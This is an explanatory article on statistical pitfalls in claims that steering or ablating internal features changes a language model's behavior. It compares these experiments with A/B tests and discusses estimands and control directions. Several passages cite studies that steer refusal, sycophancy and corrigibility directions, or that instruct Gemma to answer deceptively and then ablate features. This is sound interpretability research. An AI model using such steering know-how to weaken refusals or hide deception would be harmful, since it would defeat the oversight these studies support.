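# Statistical pitfalls in claims that steering a feature changes a model's behavior

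## How steering and ablation experiments are run

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's output in terms of its activations, and they often claim that some internal feature controls some behavior. Their evidence is usually an intervention, in which they change the feature while the model runs and check whether the text changes. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature, and ablation removes it. Both are controlled experiments with noisy outcomes and many adjustable settings, much like A/B tests, the randomized experiments in which internet companies try out changes to their products. Statisticians know the failings of A/B tests well, so the comparison is useful for judging steering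 and ablation experiments.

### Activations, directions and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a transformer's residual stream as a communication channel that all the model's components share. The stream starts with one vector per token. Each later component takes the stream's current contents as input and adds its output back. Because everything enters by addition, a change at one layer can affect every component after it. At a given layer and token position, the stream holds one vector, *h*, with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model.

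A direction is another vector, *v*, in the same space. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions, so that *h* carries more of a concept the further it extends along the matching *v*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, combines this with a second hypothesis, superposition. Under superposition, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are almost perpendicular. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept, though whether it does has to be tested empirically.

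Features mostly come from one of two places. The simpler is a difference of means:

*v* = (average *h* on prompts that show the behavior) − (average *h* on prompts that do not)

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question. One prompt ended with the answer letter that showed the behavior, and the other ended with the opposite letter. The researchers recorded *h* at that letter and averaged the differences over many pairs. Since only one token differs within a pair, most of what the prompts have in common cancels. The slightly older *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair, such as a prompt about love and one about hate, so it didn't reduce noise by averaging.

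The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation *f*ᵢ for each feature *i*, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector:

*f*ᵢ(*h*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*h*) *d*ᵢ

Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total feature activation, and the second penalty pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero. The vector *d*ᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and can serve as *v*. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary could miss up to 35% of it.

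SAE features don't come with labels, so a second language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a label is based only on the text that activates the feature, not on any influence the feature has on the output. Evidence of that influence has to come from steering experiments.

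### Adding, clamping, removing and patching

The basic steering operation replaces the activation at a chosen layer with

*h* + *c*·*v*

where *c* is the steering strength. A positive *c* adds the concept and a negative *c* subtracts it. The raw number means little by itself. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used a strength of 5 for a LLaMA model and 100 for a Gemma model, and treated both as conservative. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured the typical length of *h* in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that it grows roughly linearly with depth, so a push that is large at layer 5 is modest at layer 25. For a *v* of length one, stating *c* as a fraction of the typical length of *h* removes most of this trouble. Some latitude remains even then: *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took its directions from the last token of each prompt but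 computed the average length over all positions, including the padding that fills out short prompts.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features instead. They split *h* into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature to a fixed value *c*, and kept the error unchanged. The result is

*h* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ(*h*))·*d*ᵢ

so the push is largest where the feature was silent and shrinks where it was already active. They measured *c* in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text.

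Ablation removes a component instead of adding one. For a *v* of length one, zero-ablation subtracts the whole component of *h* along *v*, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. For an SAE feature, it sets *f*ᵢ to zero. Mean-ablation instead replaces the component with its average over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose the component along *v* always lies between 7 and 9, with a mean of 8. Zero-ablation then puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and any damage may come from how unusual that state is. Mean-ablation sets the component to 8. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean-ablation deletes information that varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset partly decides what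 the experiment removes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a further option, a replacement constant found by optimization. The choice of ablation method does not always change the conclusions. Li and Subramani zero-ablated whole groups of components and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with mean-ablation.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved values in place of the originals. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. Everything the prompts share, such as English and the form of a factual statement, stays fixed. To test whether activations are sufficient to restore a behavior, researchers patch them from a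 prompt that shows the behavior into one that doesn't. Patching in the reverse direction tests whether they are necessary, as do zero- and mean-ablation.

### One experiment from start to finish

The best-known demonstration of steering dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a public version, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

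The effect in the bridge demonstration was large enough to be clear without statistics, but the demonstration did not report how often it occurred or measure what else had changed. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported such measurements for 29 features related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was largely preserved at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. If the two studies used the same scale, the bridge demonstration used a strength well outside that range.

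Louapre, at the AI company Hugging Face, tried to reproduce the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. His account covers every stage of an ordinary experiment. Italics below mark the experimenter's free choices.

Researchers first choose a *candidate feature*. Louapre searched Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, and kept 19 whose most activating passages were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers use a statistic to choose features. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) ranks features by how much higher their average activation is on target text than on neutral text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and steers with the top three. Researchers then choose a *layer*. Louapre chose layer 15 of 32, following the common view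 that features in the middle layers represent abstract concepts, while early ones track input words and late ones track the next output. That layer had one clear Eiffel Tower feature.

The experimenter next chooses *the operation* (adding or clamping) and *the token positions*. Templeton and colleagues steered at every position, including the user's question, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered only after the question. Louapre began by adding. To set *the strength*, he ran 50 prompts at each of a range of values. Weak steering had no visible effect. At about half the typical length of *h*, the tower began to appear and fluency fell abruptly. Stronger steering produced strings of the letter E. The range of usable strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. A strength of 11 produced gibberish in reply to "Who are you?" but a sensible mention of the tower in a list of business ideas.

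Louapre split the roughly 800 instructions in Alpaca Eval, a standard test set, into one half for tuning and one half for the final evaluation. He also fixed the sampling settings, including the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. He then ran the 400 evaluation prompts through the steered model.

The outcome measure came from a judge, a second language model that scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The three scores were combined using the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any of them is zero. The comparison was the same model without steering but with a written instruction to always mention the Eiffel Tower. The prompted model averaged 1.67 and the steered model 0.44.

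The steered model's average scores were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction-following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 1.0, but the reported figure is 0.44 because the harmonic mean is calculated for each answer before averaging. The smallest non-zero harmonic mean an answer can get is 1, so an average of 0.44 implies that more than half of the steered answers scored zero on at least one scale. Later, clamping raised the concept score without lowering the others.

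Many studies report a success rate, which depends on a cut-off. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steered each feature on three prompts at a fixed strength of 5. A judge rated the change from the unsteered output on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as success. A cut-off of 3 or 5 would give a different rate for the same outputs.

Two influential studies handled the same matters quite differently: the Llama 2 study by Panickssery and colleagues, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares SAE steering with other methods on 500 concepts.

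| Choice | Panickssery and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Difference of means over prompt pairs | Several kinds, including SAE decoder directions |
| Layer | 13, after a sweep over all layers | Two fixed layers in each model |
| Strength | Multipliers of −1 and +1 | Best of 14 values for each concept |
| Test prompts | 50 multiple-choice questions | 10 instructions per concept, half to pick the strength and half to test it |
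| Outcome | Probability of the answer letter that matches the behavior | Harmonic mean of three judge scores from 0 to 2 |

Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's style of steering on Llama 3.1 with openly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to layer, steering strength and context. An experimenter who tries many settings and reports the best one will therefore tend to overstate the effect.

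Noise can also look like a steering effect. In the larger Llama 2 model that Panickssery and colleagues tested, average probabilities for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) rose clearly, from 0.45 with the vector subtracted to 0.57 without it and 0.83 with it added. For sycophancy, the corresponding figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Adding the vector seemed to reduce sycophancy slightly, but a drop of 0.03 on 50 questions could easily be chance.

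### The A/B test

An A/B test measures that kind of uncertainty for changes to a website or app. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) traces the theory to Ronald Fisher's agricultural experiments in England in the 1920s. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version (A, the control) or the changed one (B, the treatment) and records an outcome, such as whether the user buys something. Random assignment spreads frequent buyers and people with slow phones about evenly over both groups, so any difference in outcomes comes from the change or from chance.

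Take an invented shop with 10,000 users in each group, where 5.0% of group A and 5.6% of group B make a purchase. The estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect, is

√(0.050 × 0.950 / 10,000 + 0.056 × 0.944 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0032

or 0.32 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from −0.02 to 1.22 points. If the shop repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the change had no effect at all. Here it is about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. It is not the probability that the change is useless, though people often read it that way. With twice as many users and the same purchase rates, the standard error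 would fall to 0.22 points and the p-value to about 0.007.

The same arithmetic applies to steering. Louapre calculated that with 400 answers from each model, a difference in average score becomes significant at about 0.14 standard deviations, which is 1.96 × √(2/400). But a researcher can run the same prompt with and without steering, whereas a shop cannot show one customer both versions for the first time. "No effect at all" is also a poor null hypothesis for a steered model, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction changes the text.

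Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found that misleading statistical intuitions are widespread, even among companies that sell A/B testing tools. Such mistakes do more harm when companies run many experiments. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Airbnb run thousands to tens of thousands a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu. If a company tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, a threshold of 0.05 will still produce about 50 significant results, half of them apparent improvements.

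Checking results before the experiment ends makes this worse. If a team checks every morning and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false positive rate exceeds 5%, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a p-value below the threshold.

Interference is a different kind of problem because more data does not fix it. The standard calculation assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. In a ride-hailing app, a change that leads group B to book more rides also leaves fewer drivers for group A, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Simultaneous tests can also interfere with each other. For example, a larger button and a brighter one may each raise sales alone, but using both may raise sales no more than using one.

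## What a steering claim says: the quantity being estimated

Suppose researchers report that a certain feature controls refusal in some model. Readers can take that sentence in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence:

- Steering can make the model refuse on some prompt. One example is enough, provided the unsteered model answers the same prompt and the refusal returns when someone repeats the run. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's personas, an effect counts only if it appears both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, and at temperature 1. That rules out a single lucky output.
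- Steering raises the refusal rate on average. This takes a sample of prompts from a stated population, the refusal rate with and without steering, and a confidence interval for the difference.
- Steering produces refusal on nearly every prompt. An average cannot establish this, because it can hide anti-steerable prompts, on which steering moves the behavior the wrong way. The researchers have to report effects prompt by prompt. Even 60 successes out of 60 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 5%.
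- The model itself uses the feature when it refuses. This is a claim about the unsteered model, so the evidence has to involve values that the feature takes in ordinary use.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an intervention can show that changing certain activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

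### The estimand

The estimand is the exact quantity that the researchers want to estimate. Let *Y*(*x*, *i*) be the outcome on prompt *x* under intervention *i*, with *i* = 0 for no intervention. The steering effect on one prompt is

*τ*(*x*, *i*) = *Y*(*x*, *i*) − *Y*(*x*, 0)

and the average steering effect is

*θ* = average of *τ*(*x*, *i*), with *x* drawn from *D* and *i* drawn from *Π*

Here *D* is a distribution of prompts and *Π* is a distribution of interventions, each specified by its layer, token positions, operation and strength. If the researchers use a single setting, *Π* contains only that setting. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts patching and ablation scores into the same general form, as averages over a stated *D* and *Π*. For a claim about nearly every prompt, the estimand is instead the share of prompts in *D* for which *τ* exceeds some minimum.

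Take an invented refusal feature with these refusal rates:

| Prompts | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Borderline requests | 50% | 80% | 30% |

Strong steering turns most answers into gibberish, which does not count as refusal, so the refusal rate is 30% whatever the request. If 90% of the test prompts are everyday requests, the average effect is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percentage points for weak steering and 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25 points for strong steering. If 90% are borderline requests, the effects for the same model and feature are 27.2 and −15 points. Asiaee found a similar dependence in a real case, where the fidelity score of one compressed network was 0.98 or 0.56 depending on the distribution of interventions.

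Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, steered an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be more active when the model knows nothing about the person, film, city or song in a question. Earlier researchers had reported that steering with this feature makes the model abstain (give no substantive answer). When Che and Li steered at the published strength, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, abstention on 400 questions rose from 33% to 79%. On 400 new questions, they changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Raising it there to the value that the published steering reaches increased abstention by 12 points. Raising it to a value near the top of its natural range increased abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. So steering the feature raises abstention by 46 points, 12 points or hardly at all, depending on *Π*.

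In an A/B test, both distributions are mostly set in advance. *D* is whoever visits the site, and *Π* is the version the company intends to ship. Interpretability researchers choose both distributions, and have to state them for readers to know what the estimate means. The outcome *Y* is also part of the estimand. One assumption that researchers tend to leave unstated, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), is that the behavioral metric reflects the causal property of interest.

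### Running the same prompt both ways

Steering experiments differ from A/B tests mainly in that researchers can observe *τ*(*x*, *i*) for a single prompt. In the previous section's invented shop, purchases rose from 5.0% to 5.6%. Out of every 10,000 people, it could be that 60 bought only because of the new version and nobody was put off, or that all 500 who would have bought from the old version left and 560 others bought instead. Both cases produce the same data because each customer sees only one version.

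A language model retains nothing from one run to the next, so researchers can run a prompt, restore the same starting state and run it again with the intervention. Asiaee notes that the network itself contains no randomness, so the prompt and the intervention determine the output scores. The per-prompt effect is therefore exact if the outcome is a logit (the score a model computes for a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities) or if the model uses greedy decoding (temperature 0).

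In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and then ablated a set of 16 SAE features. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and 4 changed from false to true. If they had ablated the features on one group of statements and compared the answers with those from another group, as in an A/B test, they could have estimated only the net fall of about 10 percentage points in "true" answers.

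When the model samples its tokens at random, one run each way no longer gives the effect. The outcome for a prompt is then a probability, and estimating it takes repeated runs. With 20 answers each way and refusal rates of 50% and 70%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.15

so a 20-point effect on that one prompt is barely distinguishable from noise. More runs will shrink the error as far as the budget allows.

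Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic and regard claims about what a model would have written on the same prompt, under an intervention nobody ran, as largely unverifiable. This seems too strong for an edit that can be specified numerically, since anyone with access to the model can run it. But the worry is justified for claims about concepts. For example, nobody knows exactly which change in the activations amounts to the model believing that a request is harmless, so nobody can be sure they have run that intervention.

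### Evidence that the model uses a feature

A/B testing offers little guidance on the claim of use, which is that the model already relies on the feature without steering. An A/B test measures the effect of a change, such as whether a new button raises a shop's sales. Che and Li propose three tests for the claim of use. They pair questions about things the model knows with matched questions about things it doesn't. Over 148 pairs, Gemma abstains 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones, and Che and Li measure how much of this natural difference the feature accounts for.

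Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one. Its score is

(average rise in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention)

and a score of 1 means that the feature's natural value is enough to reproduce the behavior. Removal copies the value the other way and measures how much of the difference disappears. In a rescue test, the researchers disturb an earlier layer so that the feature and the behavior both change, then restore only the feature and see how much of the behavior returns. High scores for removal or rescue are evidence of use.

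| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference-of-means direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference-of-means direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 SAE features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

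The agreement features, which help a small model choose between "is" and "are", pass all three tests. The unknown-entity feature has a 46-point steering effect but accounts for little of the model's ordinary abstention. The 95% intervals for the two entity features all include zero.

Low removal scores can be misleading, because a model may hold the same information in several places. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats ablation as evidence of necessity only on the tested distribution, since another feature might compensate on a different one. Redundancy may explain the Llama result, where installing the direction nearly reproduces the behavior but removing it does almost nothing. *Many Are My Names* relies on steering instead of ablation because of this possible redundancy.

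Another of Che and Li's experiments is harder to explain by redundancy. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt uses the game's common name than when it uses a rare alias, and the known-entity feature is more active for common names. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation vector from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6, so this feature alone does not account for the benefit.

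### Why discovery scores do not give the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the activation statistics researchers use to choose candidate features do not, in general, determine the size or the sign of an intervention's effect.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method for ranking features by importance selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

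Their estimand is the first-order effect, which multiplies the change in the activations by the slope of the output in that direction:

*α* = average over prompts of *Δ*(*h*) · ∇*F*(*h*)

*F*(*h*) is the model's output as a function of the activations *h*, and *Δ*(*h*) is the change the intervention makes. The gradient ∇*F* lists how fast the output changes with each entry of *h*. For small interventions, *α* is very close to the real effect.

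A toy case with two-dimensional activations shows why observation is not enough. Two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's outputs are 2 and 6. A feature with direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 on one prompt and 1.8 on the other, so it correlates perfectly with the output. Now compare three possible models:

*F*(*h*) = 2*h*₁

*F*(*h*) = 2*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

*F*(*h*) = 2*h*₁ − 5*h*₂

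All three models output 2 and 6 on these prompts because *h*₂ is zero on both. Every correlation, difference of means or regression coefficient is therefore the same for all three. But adding *d* to the activations changes the output by 1.2 in one model, 5.2 in another and −2.8 in the last.

The general proof is similar. The activations of *n* prompts differ along at most *n* − 1 independent directions. Let *v* be perpendicular to all of those differences, and add *t* · *v* · (*h* − *h*₁) to the output function, where *h*₁ is now the activation vector of one of the prompts. The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so no statistic computed from those prompts changes. But the term changes the effect of any push with a component along *v*, and a suitable *t* can give that effect any value.

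Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, answer and length. Each group in their evaluation data had at most eleven prompts, while the activations had hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Across the four models they tested, a median of more than 99.9% of the steering push lay outside the directions that the observed prompts covered. With enough varied prompts, the activations might cover every direction, and this particular argument would no longer apply.

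Even then, a correlation could mislead. A common way to turn one into a prediction is a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's strength. Guo and colleagues prove that its error splits exactly into three parts:

probe's prediction − *α* = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The omitted-variable term arises because other things change along with the feature on natural prompts, while steering moves only the feature. In the toy case, the probe's slope is 4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3, but the effect of steering in the model *F*(*h*) = 2*h*₁ is 1.2. When the feature's strength rises by 1 on natural prompts, *h*₁ rises by 1.67, whereas steering by the same amount raises *h*₁ by only 0.6. Similarly, online shoppers who use wish lists may buy more, but giving everyone a wish list need not raise sales.

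The Stein residual comes from curvature. For example, if *F*(*h*) = *h*³ for a one-dimensional activation *h*, and two prompts give *h* = −1 and *h* = 1, the straight line through the two outputs has slope 1, but *F* has slope 3 at both points.

The edit–gradient covariance matters when an intervention changes some prompts more than others. It is zero for steering with a fixed push but usually not for ablation, which makes a large change where the feature is strong and none where it is absent. In an example from Guo and colleagues, *F*(*h*) = *h*²/4 with prompts at 0 and 2, a probe predicts an average ablation effect of −0.5, while *α* is −1. Setting *h* to zero changes the output by 0 on one prompt and −1 on the other, so the true average is −0.5. The probe happens to match it. The example therefore also shows a limit of their estimand, *α*, which is wrong here because it relies on the gradient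 and ablation is not a small change.

Whether gradients predict the effects of real ablations must therefore be tested. Guo and colleagues tested four model-SAE pairs on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They measured the log-probability of the answer, in standard deviations. The first column below compares *α* with the probe's coefficient for steering, and the others compare predictions with the results of ablating one feature at a time.

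| Model | Median size of *α* relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes' 17–35% is below chance in large part because of how Guo and colleagues counted. Their probe used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which they scored as a wrong sign. When they fitted probes to averages over all positions, predictions of no change almost vanished, but the predicted sign was still opposite to that of *α* in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

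The steering test covered the 380 combinations of feature and task with the largest probe coefficients. The sign of *α* was correct for all 380, while the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the agreement does little more than confirm that the gradients are right. A harder test used a push as large as the feature's highest observed activation, and *α* still had the correct sign in 93–98% of cases. At five times that size, *α* was off by more than half for most of the features that the ranking method had selected. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum activation, and a gradient is a poor substitute for running the experiment at that size.

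The choice of score also changes which features look promising. Guo and colleagues checked which scores ranked the most steerable feature first in each of 28 combinations of model and task. For small pushes, *α* ranked it first in all 28, the ranking method in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. About 3 would be expected by chance. For pushes of five times the maximum activation, *α* ranked it first in only 5.

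Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Of the 100 features best aligned with a probe for truthfulness, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. They then chose features using half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features on both lists flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. The gap between 12% and 8.5% is much smaller than the gap between 27% and 6% in their abstract, so the probe's features were of some use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, for several tasks and steering methods, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal.

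### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the same gap as a difference between input features, which mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which mainly affect the text it writes. To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first project a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and list the 20 tokens the direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then measure the probability and rank of the list's highest-ranked token.

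One feature in an early layer was most active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

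Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. This supports Ronge and colleagues' warning about feature labels.

Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This increase is partly expected because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because a judge scores the text for the concept. On AxBench, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results that Wu and colleagues published, but Arad and colleagues' own rerun without the filter already scored higher than those results. Compared with that rerun, the filter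 raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other.

The filter also changes the estimand. AxBench assigns each concept a particular SAE feature, so when a feature fails the filter, its concept drops out of the average. The higher score is relevant to someone who can choose freely among features that steer well, but someone who needs to steer toward one given concept should expect a result closer to the unfiltered average.

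## What a steered model should be compared with

A researcher who says that a feature controls refusal is making a claim about that feature in particular. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered model can't establish this claim, because it doesn't show whether a hundred other directions would raise refusal just as much. In an A/B test, a comparison with the current version is usually enough, because the company only has to decide whether to replace it.

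### Why "no effect at all" is the wrong null hypothesis

The usual significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the average steering effect *θ* is exactly zero. This is almost certainly false before anyone runs the experiment. For a small push, the change in a logit on prompt *x* is about

*τ*(*x*) ≈ *c* · (*v* · *g*(*x*))

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. For the average to be exactly zero, *v* would have to be exactly perpendicular to the average gradient. A random direction in a space of *d* dimensions is only nearly perpendicular to it. Its effect is typically 1/√*d* of the largest effect that any direction of the same length could have, or 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

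An effect that small may go unnoticed in a small sample, but more prompts will expose it. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the effect from prompt to prompt, the test statistic for *n* prompts is about

*z* = *θ*√*n* / *σ*

and values beyond 1.96 count as significant. An average effect of 0.02*σ* gives a *z* of 0.2 on 100 prompts, 2 on 10,000 and 4 on 40,000. Gentler steering doesn't help. Halving a small *c* halves both *θ* and *σ*, so *z* stays the same. With enough prompts, nearly every feature becomes significant, and so does nearly every random direction.

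Most steering experiments use far fewer than 10,000 prompts, but they also steer much more strongly. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo with a direction taken from a probe and, separately, with one random direction. It measured an outcome labelled SOCIAL, using 100 matched random seeds per condition. The random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 (p = 0.007) and by 7.8 points at 32 (p = 0.004), so by the usual test this direction would count as controlling the behavior.

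Researchers therefore need comparisons that exclude specific rival explanations:

| Compared with | What a clear win rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random direction | Any push of that size would have done it | Other meaningful directions may do it too |
| Unrelated feature | Any direction that the model uses would have done it | A simpler method may find a better direction |
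| Difference-of-means direction | One subtraction would have worked as well as the SAE | A prompt may work better than either |
| Randomized network | The method gives such results even where nothing has been learned | The trained model may not use the feature |
| Instruction in the prompt | Asking the model would have worked as well | How the behavior arises inside the model |
| Smallest effect worth caring about | The effect is real but trivial | Other directions may have the same effect |

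### Matched random directions

According to Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, the standard control is a set of random directions with the same length as the steering vector. They argue that equal length does not guarantee an equal disturbance. They measure disturbance by the KL divergence *κ* between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small pushes along a *v* of length one,

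*κ* ≈ ½ *c*² *s*(*v*)

where *s*(*v*) describes how sensitive the probabilities are to that direction. Suppose *s* is 4 for the feature and 0.04 for a random direction. At equal length, the feature then disturbs the output 100 times as much, and the random push would have to be 10 times as long to match it. A control matched only by length would be far too weak, and the feature would look more special than it is.

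Luo and colleagues measured *κ* on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior. Matching on the test prompts would be a mistake, because the disturbance there includes the effect the researchers want to measure.

They applied this to a difference-of-means direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. On 128 questions, steering with it shifted the logit margin between two answers by 4.23 on average. They then steered with three sets of 320 control directions at nearly the same *κ*. The first set was fully random. The second consisted of random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, they rebuilt the steering vector from the same prompt pairs, but randomly chose which prompt in each pair counted as showing the behavior. The last column of the table uses the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

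| Control directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Effects above 4.23 | Cosine with the feature of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with coin flips | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The feature beat every fully random direction, but one in twenty of them had more than half its effect.

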